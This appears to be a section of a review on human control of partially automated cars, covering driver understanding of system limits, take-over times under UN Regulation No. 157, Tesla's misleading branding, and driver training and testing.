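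Suryana and colleagues conclude that participants formally satisfied that part of the tracing condition because they knew they had to stay alert, even though their behaviour varied. This seems too generous, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require an understanding of what the system can do. A person can know that she must keep her hands on the wheel without knowing what the car fails to detect. The interviews are good evidence that these users knew their duties, but much weaker evidence that they knew the system's limits.

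Participants generally reported being more alert and readier to intervene with the Beta than with Autopilot. One felt less prepared on Autopilot because it had "never done as much wrong". Tesla had warned Beta users that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Knowing how a system fails may keep people attentive, but the Beta's actual mistakes may have affected participants more than the warning did. Participants also often used Autopilot on quiet motorways, where attention drifts more easily.

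To assess the tracking condition, the researchers compared what participants said about four safety features with Tesla's descriptions, and noted whether the drivers felt safe. Over 80% of the mentions of lane departure avoidance and of blind-spot monitoring were favourable on both counts. Results for automatic emergency braking and collision warnings were mixed. One driver had to take over because the car was about to run over a piece of wood at highway speed. Another described phantom braking, which is braking for an obstacle that is not there. A third driver's display rebooted about every three seconds, with a loud collision warning each time, and the driver thought an uninformed user would not have known what to do.

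This comparison cannot distinguish a faulty feature from a mistaken driver. One participant said that the car had only a front collision warning and would detect nothing from the side, except perhaps at very low speed. But Tesla describes side warnings too. The study counts the remark as a failure of the feature, but the driver's mental model may have been wrong.

*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same interviews, looked at remarks about braking, accelerating, lane changing and lane keeping. In 50 instances, a driver said how safe they felt when the car had not done what they wanted, and in 13 of these the driver felt safe. Some had good reason to. One kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking, and another had come to trust the car's lane choices after it chose lanes that did not look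 faster but turned out to be.

Feeling safe or in control is therefore poor evidence of understanding. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving simulator study, notes that drivers may report being in control even when they have little ability or authority to influence the outcome.

The Tesla participants were also unusual. The researchers recruited them mainly through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had selected the Beta users partly by their safety scores. Ordinary owners probably know less. Neither paper gives the share of users who are wrong about their car's limits, which is the figure a regulator would most want.

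### Does information improve take-over decisions?

An experiment can test whether telling people about a system changes what they do. In *Should I take over?* (2019), Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues asked whether the information in an owner's manual makes a driver's mental model match what the car can do.

The researchers divided 28 participants into two groups. One received no information about a partially automated car, and the other received specific information about its functions and limitations. Each participant sat in a driving simulator and watched videos of the car driving itself in city traffic. Participants pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever they felt the car could no longer cope and they would have taken over on a real road. The researchers had used the system descriptions to decide beforehand which videos required a take-over.

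The information did not appear to help participants decide correctly when to take over and when to rely on the car, and their mental models did not seem to change enough. Boelhouwer and colleagues concluded that owner's manuals may not be sufficient, and that drivers may need in-car support suited to the driver and the situation.

The result is more striking because the design favoured the informed group, the only one to receive the descriptions that determined the correct answers. But with about 14 people in each group, if the split was even, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants judged videos without driving, so the study tested their decisions and not their ability to take the wheel. It is fair evidence that giving people a description is an unreliable way to teach them a system's limits. It does not show that knowing the limits is useless, because the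 participants may never have absorbed them.

*Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (Boelhouwer et al., 2020) supports this reading. This simulator study compared an information brochure with a tutor that taught drivers about the automation as they drove. The study had three sessions, and the tutor group had the tutor only in the first. Participants had to use the automation when they thought it was safe and turn it off when it was not. The tutor group used the automation correctly more often than the brochure group.

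However, Forster and colleagues, also in 2019, reported that an owner's manual and an interactive tutorial both help drivers form mental models. The two results are compatible if people differ in how closely they read, or if some manuals are much better than others. Requirements should therefore call for a test of what the driver understands, rather than a signature confirming that she has received the manual.

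### Names and advertising

Many drivers form a mental model of the system before they open the manual, based partly on the product's name. Someone who buys a function called "Full Self-Driving" has reason to think the car drives itself. The seller then has to use the owner's manual to correct a belief it encouraged.

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla over its advertising from May 2021 onwards, mostly on its website, according to SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*. Tesla had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars could not operate autonomously. It later changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving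 (Supervised)".

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and concluded that the use of "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. According to the ruling, Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the term "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days.

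In February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had complied by ending its use of "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid suspension.

European regulators have since obtained a bigger change. In October 2026, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Tesla did not change the American name. *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (Claims Journal, 2026) attributes the change to Tesla's effort to get the system approved in Europe.

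The California ruling establishes that the marketing was legally misleading, but it does not measure how many drivers believed it or how many crashes followed. Comparing European and American owners could now provide some of that evidence, although their roads, rules and software versions may also differ. New advertising does not correct the beliefs of people who bought their cars in 2021, so Tesla would need to contact them directly.

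Misleading names also weaken the case for blaming the driver, which for Matthias depends on what the manual tells her. Tesla's manual for China makes drivers responsible for learning the limitations of assisted steering, which is reasonable only if the company's advertisements do not contradict what the manual says about those limitations. A common vocabulary would help, and AV-DRIVE, a British group concerned with educating drivers about their responsibilities, has published a communications toolkit with separate plain-language terms for self-driving and assisted driving.

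### When the software changes

A carmaker can update a car's driving software overnight, and the driver's knowledge of the system may then be out of date. One Tesla user recalled that automatic lane changes were almost always unsafe when the feature first came out, but had become about as safe as the user's own. Software that learns poses a deeper problem. If even its programmers cannot predict its behavior, as Matthias feared, no manual can describe it fully, and a requirement to know the system cannot be met.

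Controllers mostly need to know a system's limits and the signs of failure, not its internal workings. None of the seven questions in the table is about software. People use candles safely without knowing any chemistry, and a driver can know that her car may not stop for a stationary lorry without knowing how it processes camera images.

But updates can change a function's limits as well as its workings. A driver who doesn't know that a function has improved is merely more cautious than she needs to be, but if it has become worse, or a familiar chime has a new meaning, her old knowledge is dangerous. Souman and colleagues note that testing may have to continue after a car goes on sale, to evaluate updates, and the driver's knowledge needs to be tested again too. One workable rule would be that when an update changes the answer to any of the seven questions, the function stays off until the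 driver has shown that she knows the new answer. Other updates would require nothing from her.

Specifying this knowledge is harder when nobody can state the system's limits precisely. Tesla's Model S manual states clearly that Autosteer will not steer around an object partly in the lane. For an object that blocks the lane completely, however, it says that the car "may not stop" in some cases. A driver cannot work out which cases those are, so the only safe rule to learn is that the car never stops for such objects. That rule is easy to remember, and it stays safe after an update that improves the braking.

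Signs of failure are also less dependable than the reply assumes. When a system makes an error without warning, the first sign may be that the car is not slowing down, which a driver reading a message will not see. The reply therefore works for systems whose makers can state the limits and whose failures come with a warning. With any other system, the driver has to watch the road constantly, and teaching her more about the car will do little to make that easier.

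## Checking that the controller has the time and skill to take over

A driver who knows exactly what her car's automation can't handle still needs time to act on that knowledge. Suppose a Level 3 system is driving her along a motorway while she reads messages on her phone, and the car chimes because it has detected roadworks ahead. She now has to go through seven stages to take over.

| Stage | What she does | What can slow her down |
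|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | Hears the chime or feels a vibration | A request that appears only on a display |
| Look up | Moves her eyes from the phone to the road | A message on the instrument panel |
| Free the hands | Puts the phone down, takes the wheel, finds the pedals | Anything she is holding |
| Understand the scene | Finds the lanes, the traffic and the reason for the request | Heavy traffic |
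| Decide | Chooses to brake, steer or carry on | Several reasonable options |
| Act | Brakes, steers or switches the system off | Controls she rarely uses |
| Regain steady control | Holds her lane and distance as well as she normally does | A long spell without driving |

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, also describe resuming control as a series of mental and physical stages. The stages can overlap, and a driver can grab the wheel before she has checked a mirror or understood the scene. Her first reaction is therefore a poor measure of when she is ready to drive. Researchers usually measure take-over time, which runs from the request to take over, or from the event that requires it, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. This measure leaves out the last stage and may end before she has understood any of the scene.

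*Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, by UDV, the accident research body of the German insurers, reports a test of 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a static simulator. After a very distracting drive, 90% of them had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7, and had switched the system off within 7 to 8. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and the speedometer, which the researchers treated as signs that a driver was aware of the situation, so some of them were probably driving for several seconds before they knew what was behind them.

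### What the average take-over time measures

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average take-over times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation between conditions, so it understates how much individual drivers differ.

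Much of the range comes from how urgent the researchers made the situation. Drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds. In studies that compared a long time budget with a short one, drivers with the long budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with more time use it to check their mirrors and adjust their seating position. A fast take-over can be a bad sign. Several studies found severe braking or steering when drivers had little time.

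Other comparisons within studies show what a requirement could change:

| Comparison | Effect on mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Having the eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s slower |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | 0.29 s slower |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Getting a request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
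| Getting a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal* | 1.41 s faster |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 s faster |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

The effect of practice suggests that an ordinary motorist would need longer than the average of 2.72 seconds to take over. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the times came from drivers who had just practised. A motorist who has to take over once a month is more like a driver on the first attempt. The averages also exclude anyone who never reacted.

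The use of simulators may have the opposite effect. Only five of the studies used a real car, and people may react more slowly when they know they cannot be hurt. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite an experiment in which drivers responded faster on the road than in a simulator, and others in which they became faster over several rides. They also cite on-road research by Kim and colleagues (2025) that found mode confusion after a Level 3 system had handed back control. A driver can take over quickly and still be wrong about what the car is doing. (Their own study used eight professional driving assessors, who mostly stayed attentive even though the system did not require it.)

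### When drivers look at the road again

In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) measured where drivers look instead of how soon they act. Thirty Volvo employees (mean age 39, standard deviation 10.5 years) travelled on a ring road in Gothenburg with a speed limit of 70 or 80 km/h. The car seemed to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was driving it with hidden controls. Each participant received four take-over requests and had six seconds to respond by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel. The researchers used video to code where each driver was looking ten times a second.

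At the moment of the takeover request, 37% of gazes were on the road ahead. One second later only 8% were, because most drivers looked at the message that came with the request on the instrument panel. During the six seconds drivers had to take over, the median driver looked at the road only 34% of the time. Drivers did not return to their normal level of about 71% until 15 seconds after the request. Their gaze did not improve measurably over the four requests, although people in other studies took over faster with practice.

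The message caused part of the delay because it included a bar that shrank as time ran out, and another display showed how long the driver still had to hold the buttons. Showing the request on the windscreen might bring drivers' eyes back sooner, though Pipkorn and colleagues warn that a driver may then look at the message instead of the road behind it. The participants worked for a carmaker and knew that somebody in the back could intervene. They also faced no emergency, and an urgent hazard might have made them look up faster.

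Still, this is better evidence about readiness than a simulator reaction time, because it comes from real traffic and compares automated driving with manual driving. It also roughly agrees with the 12 to 15 seconds in the UDV simulator. But fifteen seconds is when the group as a whole returned to normal, and some of the thirty drivers probably took longer, so it is not a safe upper limit. Looking at the road is also necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient.

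### Setting the time from the slow end

A car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 167 metres in 10 seconds. At 130 km/h it covers about 361 metres in 10 seconds and 542 metres in 15. To give 15 seconds' notice at 130 km/h, a system must therefore identify a problem more than half a kilometre away, using its sensors, a map or a signal from the road.

These distances are expensive to achieve, so a designer has a reason to design for the average driver. That would work poorly because reaction times have a long tail of slow responses. Zhang and colleagues found in 14 studies that the mean was 1.123 times the median. If individual take-over times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for such data, with this ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, then the median is about 2.4 seconds. The ratio of mean to median equals exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, so σ is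 about 0.48. The median and σ can be used to calculate how many drivers would be too late.

| Time allowed | Drivers who are too late | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s (the mean) | 40% | 45 m | 98 m |
| 5.4 s | 5% | 90 m | 195 m |
| 7.4 s | 1% | 123 m | 267 m |
| 10.7 s | 0.1% | 178 m | 386 m |

A time budget equal to the mean would be too short for two drivers in five. If 100,000 cars each issue one take-over request a week, even a 1% rate of late take-overs would mean 52,000 a year.

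The table is only an illustration, and real times are probably longer, because it counts the first action as success and the studies behind it left out people who did not respond. Zhang and colleagues say their results cannot show what time budget is safe, because crashes depend on the extreme cases and their data are averages. They also found that conditions with a higher mean time tended to have a larger standard deviation (correlation 0.82), so anything that slows the average driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

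Takeover times also vary widely when drivers are not rushed. According to EE World, a trade publication, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people aged 20 to 52 to take over at 70 mph in a simulator without any emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed a car travels about 59 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7. Some of the slow drivers were surely taking their time, so 25.7 seconds does not measure how long anyone needed. But a carmaker that gives every driver eight seconds is relying on the slow ones to hurry when they need to, and it should have to show that they do.

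Showing that drivers will rarely fail to take over in time requires more participants than most studies have. If 30 drivers all take over in time, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A carmaker would need to test 299 drivers without a failure to show that no more than 1% are late, and about 3,000 to show that no more than 0.1% are. It should also count a take-over as successful only if the driver has checked the traffic and is holding the lane steadily, which will make the measured take-over times longer.

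No time budget is long enough for a driver who has fallen asleep. A requirement therefore needs to set a time budget that suits slow drivers and specify that the vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition when the driver does not respond.

### UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains both. It sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, the first Level 3 systems allowed on the road. Souman, van Weperen and van Dam (2021), in *An overview of standards and evaluation criteria*, considered an earlier version the most concrete standard they had found for how drivers and automated vehicles interact. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties that apply it.

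The main rules for the driver, in the version that took effect in January 2023, are as follows.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Roads | No pedestrians or cyclists, and a physical separation between the two directions of traffic |
| Speed | Up to 60 km/h, or up to 130 km/h if the system can change lanes during its own stopping manoeuvre |
| Take-over request, which the regulation calls a transition demand | Immediately for a fault or an unexpected event; for a foreseeable event, early enough for the car to stop before it |
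| Form of the request | A visual signal plus sound or vibration, becoming stronger within 4 seconds |
| Automatic stop | No earlier than 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure |
| Driver's presence | A request if she is out of her seat for more than a second or unfastens her belt |
| Driver's availability | A warning unless the car has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds; a request if the warning lasts 15 seconds |

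The UN has amended the regulation since then. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a fourth supplement to the 2023 version as adopted. GRVA, the UN's working party on automated vehicles, sent another for a vote in June 2026. A carmaker or licensing authority should check each value against the latest consolidated text before relying on it.

The system has to keep driving during the ten seconds and must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle in its lane at any speed at which it operates, so the ten seconds are not the time left before a crash. A car that meets this rule would have braked for the broken-down lorry in the opening example. If the driver doesn't respond within that time, the car slows down, turns on its hazard lights and stops.

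Under the regulation, the car should aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² during this stop. From 130 km/h, stopping at that rate takes about 9 seconds and 163 metres. For a foreseeable event such as a motorway exit, the request has to come at least 361 + 163 = 524 metres ahead if the car keeps its speed until it starts to brake. From 60 km/h the distance is 167 + 35 = 202 metres. A driver at 130 km/h has about 19 seconds between the request and standstill, which is more than the 15 seconds in the Gothenburg study, although the car is braking for the last nine.

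The regulation gives less protection to a driver who takes over in three seconds without understanding the scene than to one who does nothing for ten. During a takeover request, the system can switch off once the driver has taken hold of the wheel and the car has confirmed that she is attentive. One sign of attention is enough, such as looking mainly at the road ahead or into a mirror. She could pass this check three seconds after the request and then look back at the instrument panel, as the drivers in Gothenburg did repeatedly. The regulation does not allow the car to switch automatically to lane centring or cruise control afterwards, so she has the whole driving task at once. Emergency braking stays on, and the car may reduce its steering support gradually.

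A designer could fix this by having the car confirm that the driver has checked a mirror as well as glanced ahead before it hands over control. Forceful steering or braking would bypass this requirement, because nobody should have to pass a camera check to avoid a collision. The requirement might annoy drivers who are ready sooner, but it would come closer to testing whether they understand the situation.

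The availability check can also be slow. A driver who falls asleep just after a blink may go up to 30 seconds before the car classifies her as unavailable. The warning may last another 15 seconds before the car issues a takeover request, and the car begins its automatic stop at least 10 seconds after that. If the carmaker uses the full periods, 55 seconds pass before the car begins to stop, and at 130 km/h it travels almost two kilometres in that time. This is acceptable only if the system can handle everything it encounters on the way.

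The exception for severe failures is harder to defend because the driver could have much less than ten seconds to help. If the brakes fail or a tyre suddenly loses pressure, the car may start its stopping manoeuvre immediately and may no longer meet the regulation's other requirements. Carmakers have to declare which failures the exception covers, and regulators should ask how often those failures are likely to occur.

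The regulation also requires the car to suspend films and other activities on its built-in displays when it issues a request, but the car can't do this to a phone in the driver's hand. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if a take-over could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead. The recommendation seems right, since putting down a phone takes more than a second and a display that switches itself off adds no delay.

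Drivers should expect takeover requests fairly often. Bazilinskyy and colleagues list bad weather, roadworks, tunnels, merges and darkness among the conditions that end automated driving, and some carmakers have paused their Level 3 systems partly because the operating domain is so narrow.

### Skill that drivers lose

A driver who has enough time to take over also needs to be able to drive well when she does. Automation can reduce her skill within minutes or over months, and the evidence is stronger for the loss within minutes.

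Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Aftereffects*, report that simulator studies have found worse manual driving, delayed responses and more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres just after automation ends. The effects seemed more severe after longer periods of automation. The drivers still knew how to drive, but they had probably lost their feel for the speed, the steering and the traffic, much as Bainbridge's process operators needed time in the control room before a shift.

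The claim that drivers lose skill through months of disuse is mainly an inference from Bainbridge's argument about operators of automated systems. The inference is plausible, but unlike those operators, motorists still drive by hand wherever the system does not work. Suppose a commuter makes 400 trips a year of 50 minutes each, and a Level 3 system drives for the 40 minutes of each trip spent on the motorway. Her manual driving falls from about 333 hours a year to about 67. She still gets plenty of practice at junctions and in town, but almost none at changing lanes or keeping her distance at 110 km/h, the skills she would need to take over on a motorway.

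Total driving experience is therefore a poor check on her skill. A better check would record how recently she had driven by hand on a motorway, and compare her lane keeping, braking and mirror checks after a take-over with her normal driving. The Gothenburg study compared gaze in the same way. To decide how often people need practice, researchers would have to test the same drivers before and after a year or more of using such a system, along with similar drivers who had not used one.

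Bainbridge's last irony applies here too. A more reliable system gives the driver less practice in taking over, and each request to do so may surprise her more. An occasional planned take-over on a quiet, straight road would give her some practice, provided the car kept its safety functions on.

### Differences between drivers, fatigue, alcohol and illness

Although people's reactions slow with age, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on take-over time within studies, including comparisons of groups averaging 20 and 70 years. This may be because older drivers take over promptly even when they could wait, or because they become less absorbed in other activities. The finding is a reason not to set an age limit based on take-over time alone. However, the evidence is thinner for people over 80, and volunteers for a simulator study may be healthier than other people their age.

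Habits and current condition probably matter more. Someone who always keeps her phone in a holder may be quicker than a younger driver with a laptop on his knees, and the same person may be much slower at the end of a night shift. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse drowsiness because many studies did not record it, and they name fatigue and alcohol as possible hidden influences on their results. The 1.19-second delay for drivers whose eyes had been closed comes from only a few studies, and a driver who is deeply asleep will probably need far longer, since she also has to wake up properly before she can judge the traffic.

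A carmaker should therefore test more than rested, sober volunteers who know that a request is coming. It could use a simulator or closed track to test tired drivers and, where ethics rules allow, drivers who have had a legal amount of alcohol. If these drivers need three seconds more than rested, sober ones, the time budget should include that extra time, since many people will use a motorway system when they are tired.

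The checks in Regulation No. 157 work best when a driver has stopped responding. A driver who faints no longer moves deliberately or presses the controls, so the car should detect this and eventually stop. In a system limited to 60 km/h, this may mean stopping in its lane, which is still much safer than a driver fainting in a manually driven car.

A drunk driver can blink, move her head and face the road, so she may pass every check that the regulation gives as an example. A driver with a bad migraine or the early signs of low blood sugar may pass them too. When the car requests a take-over, such a driver will probably take the wheel, and the car will register a successful take-over. Unless the car can detect impairment as well as sleep, the driver has to be fit to drive for the whole trip, including the parts when the car is driving itself.

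## Training and examining drivers of automated cars

Most people who buy an automated car can drive it away without showing that they know how to use it. Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues (2020) observed in *A practitioner’s View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners* that current practice did not require drivers to know how the automation works, and that drivers learned little about it when they bought the car.

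### Ways to teach the system

Written information is the cheapest method and, given the mixed findings on owner's manuals, probably the least reliable. When handing over the car, a dealer can answer questions and let the buyer try the controls. But the handover happens only once, the salesperson has a reason to praise the system, and a second owner may never get a handover. A tutorial that drivers must finish before they can switch on the function would also reach second owners.

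Active teaching has somewhat better support. *Introducing ADAS Evaluation into a Driving Exam* (Kharkwal, 2023), a master's thesis from Delft, reviews research on teaching people to use advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), such as adaptive cruise control. Payre and colleagues (2017) found that drivers performed better with automation after training that explained its logic. Ebnali and colleagues (2019) found that interactive lessons helped drivers form better mental models and trust automation more appropriately. Video lessons showed promise for older adults.

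There is less evidence on retention. Drivers had Boelhouwer's in-car tutor only in the first session, and some of its benefit may have lasted beyond that session. It is unclear whether a driver would still remember the lesson after a year without meeting the situation it covered.

Other studies in Kharkwal's review found that formal training had fairly limited effects on behaviour, attitudes and knowledge compared with experience in the car. However, drivers learn from experience only what they happen to encounter, which weakens the apparent case for letting people learn as they drive. Heikoop and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which drivers accustomed to adaptive cruise control responded faster to a potentially dangerous situation. They showed no such advantage when the car steered itself, with or without cruise control.

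Drivers can also pick up bad habits with experience. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study of people new to Level 2 automation. The longer these drivers used it, the more they reported doing other things at the wheel, and the less uncomfortable they felt about not monitoring it closely. Supervised practice can correct such habits early, at least while the instructor is in the car. In a simulator, drivers can also practise for rare hazards, for example by meeting three stationary lorries in an hour.

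### Test scores and crashes

Drivers who do better on a test after training will not necessarily crash less often. Most of the studies above measured understanding, trust or performance over a short period. Kharkwal concluded that researchers still needed to find out how well trained skills carry over to real automated driving.

Even the ordinary driving test predicts crashes poorly. Studies in Kharkwal's review found that men outperform women on the test but have a disproportionate share of crashes afterwards. Candidates who made many minor errors had slightly more crashes later, but they also drove more. Researchers cannot compare the crash records of people who pass and people who fail, because those who fail are not allowed to drive.

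A carmaker could provide better evidence by randomly assigning new owners to different kinds of training and comparing their crashes over several years. Until someone does this, the case for training rests on the reasonable assumption that a driver who brakes for a lorry in a simulator is more likely to brake for one on the road.

### How experts used a Level 3 system

An examiner also needs a standard of good driving with automation. To look for one, Bazilinskyy and colleagues recruited ten assessors from CBR, the Dutch driver-testing organisation, all of whom train new examiners. They analysed data from only eight of them because the audio recordings of the other two had technical problems. The eight were six men and two women who each drove more than 20,000 km a year.

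Each participant sat in the back of a Renault Espace, at a dummy steering wheel and pedals that copied the movements of the real ones. A wall hid the front seats and held a screen showing a live view of the road ahead, and two small monitors served as side mirrors. In front, a professional driver imitated an automated lane keeping system by staying in the centre of the lane and driving at 60 km/h or less. A tablet changed colour to show whether the system was off, available, active or requesting a take-over. Participants switched the system on or took over by pressing two buttons on the wheel.

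The drives took place on congested Dutch roads in November 2024. The researchers told participants they did not have to watch the road while the system was active, and asked them to think aloud. An experimenter used a hidden keyboard to trigger take-over requests for events such as roadworks, nearby motorcycles or a gap of more than five seconds to the car ahead, and could also trigger them at random.

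The driving phase lasted 72.6 minutes on average, although an equipment failure ended one drive after 11 minutes. Participants received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests, with the urgent ones including four that began as non-urgent and escalated. They also took control 43 times without a request.

The analysis produced five themes, which Bazilinskyy and colleagues turned into suggestions for assessing drivers.

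| Theme | What participants did or reported | What an examiner could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the surroundings | Looked at the mirrors at once to find the free space around the car | A full check before the candidate steers, brakes or accelerates |
| Understanding the cause | Felt confused when a request had no visible reason | The candidate identifies the reason, or at least looks for it |
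| Stepping in early | Took over because the car was slow or left a large gap | A voluntary take-over when the system disrupts the traffic flow |
| Continuous supervision | Kept watching the road and mirrors while the system drove | Spoken commentary or visible monitoring |
| Controls and mode awareness | Checked who was driving; one pressed the buttons too soon and got no response | The candidate confirms the mode and uses the controls reliably |

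These drivers were free to look away but mostly kept watching the road. One briefly checked his phone, and another said that "Hands-off, brain-off" did not work for him. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that the assessors treated the system much like a Level 2 system. They propose that drivers should have to show that they can supervise actively before they are allowed to use a system that lets them disengage. They compare this to pilots, who must master manual flight before training on advanced autopilots.

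The comparison supports teaching people to drive by hand first. It gives less support to testing Level 3 drivers on continuous supervision, because the system is meant to remove that task. If the system is safe only when drivers supervise it, the carmaker should sell it as Level 2.

The assessors' behaviour may also reflect their profession more than Level 3 automation. They have spent years supervising other people's driving, ready to intervene. One participant attributed his alertness to his job, and another expected ordinary drivers to check their mirrors less often. Thinking aloud about traffic also makes people pay attention to it.

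Participants also resumed driving often, about 127 times in 581 minutes if every request led to a take-over, or roughly once every four and a half minutes. Few people would start a film if they expected to be interrupted that often. Bazilinskyy and colleagues likewise suggest that constant attention may take less effort than switching between driving and other activities so often. Researchers can observe many take-overs in a 73-minute drive, but not how the same person would behave after six months of quiet commuting.

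The simulation also had weaknesses. The information form told participants that the system was simulated, so their trust in it may differ from a buyer's trust in a real product. The four experimenters who ran the sessions differed in how often they issued requests and in what kind they issued. The search for traffic jams sometimes led onto roads with traffic lights, where a real system of this kind would not normally operate, and one participant guessed that the lights had caused a request.

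A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, identified the themes in the transcripts and chose the quotations. A researcher checked the quotations against the recordings, and three other models produced largely similar themes, so the list is probably not an artefact of one model. But all four models received the same prompt, a request for "human requirements during transitions of control", so the themes could be expected to come out as requirements. Comparing them with themes that experienced researchers had found independently would be a better check, as Bazilinskyy and colleagues acknowledge.

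The study is most useful as a list of things to look for. Any test should include checking the mirrors and confirming which mode the car is in, and an examiner can observe both. Bazilinskyy and colleagues do not set pass marks for ordinary drivers, leaving that to further research.

### Can people learn to monitor?

Eleven Dutch examiners took part in a focus group that Heikoop and colleagues held in September 2018. They would probably have objected to a test of continuous supervision. Their doubts about teaching people to monitor came from their own work, which consists largely of monitoring candidates.

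They even recommended removing Levels 3 and 4, because they expected these levels to make drivers monitor more. This part of the argument is mistaken, since neither level requires anyone to watch the road while the feature is on. The objection is much stronger against Level 2.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. The assessors showed that trained professionals can supervise a system for about an hour, and the examiners said that such supervision takes extensive training. Neither study tested whether ordinary drivers can learn it. The focus group lasted only about two hours, and its findings are opinions that the researchers reconstructed from minutes and the lead author's memory. The studies are also not fully independent, because CBR employees took part in both and Daniël Heikoop is an author of both papers.

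The examiners disagreed about how to teach drivers everything else. Some thought that people could learn how a system behaves only through repeated exposure, since they cannot see how it makes decisions. Others wanted training to explain those decisions step by step. The group's examples support giving at least some lessons. Drivers brake at the first beep of a parking sensor. They also forget that adaptive cruise control is on when they leave a busy motorway, and the car speeds up on the exit. An instructor can explain both problems in a few minutes, and should do so before drivers encounter them on the road.

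### Professional test drivers

California sets much higher standards for people who test automated cars than for people who buy them. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a test driver to know the technology's limitations and be able to drive safely in all test conditions. The company must also make sure the driver meets the following requirements.

| Subject | Requirement for a test driver |
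|---|---|
| Licence | A valid licence for the previous three years, and a test operator's permit |
| Driving record | No more than one violation point, and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone |
| Alcohol and drugs | No conviction for driving under the influence, and no related licence suspension, in the previous ten years |
| Knowledge of the system | Lessons behind the wheel with an experienced driver on what the system can and cannot do |
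| Emergency skills | Defensive driving, with practice in recovering from hazardous situations |
| Experience | Instruction that matches the driver's experience to the maturity of the technology |
| Later checks | Continuous enrolment in a driving-record programme, and immediate removal of anyone who no longer qualifies |

Drivers of heavy automated lorries must also follow limits on working hours and join a drug and alcohol testing programme.

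The company designs the course and sends an outline to the DMV. The rules set no minimum hours or pass mark. Test drivers must complete the course, but only the rules for remote staff explicitly require an assessment as well. So even this system relies heavily on the company's judgement.

Prototypes justify stricter rules because they can fail in new ways. But the rules cover only vehicles designed for Levels 3 to 5. A customer who tries an early-access Level 2 function on public roads needs none of these qualifications, although she has to watch the road as constantly as a test driver does. Applying the whole list to the public would exclude many people whose past mistakes have nothing to do with automation. The parts most worth copying are the behind-the-wheel lesson and the rule that matches a driver's experience to the maturity of the system.

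### Automation in the driving test

When Kharkwal reviewed driving tests in 2023, no country evaluated candidates' knowledge, skill or behaviour with the assistance systems in the study. The Netherlands, the United States and Australia had taken definite steps towards doing so.

In January 2023, CBR added assistance systems to its guidance on what candidates should do in the practical test. Before driving, they should find out which systems affect the car and how they work, and check that the sensors and cameras are clean. On the road, they should keep monitoring the car and the traffic, respond to warnings, and switch a system on or off when the situation requires it. Candidates may use any system except automated parking, and the examiner judges how well they manage the systems they use. But they don't have to use any, so a candidate who leaves them all off can pass without showing most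 of these skills.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2026) still describe assessing Level 3 skills as something licensing authorities need to prepare for, so a compulsory test on automation appears to remain a proposal, at least in the Netherlands.

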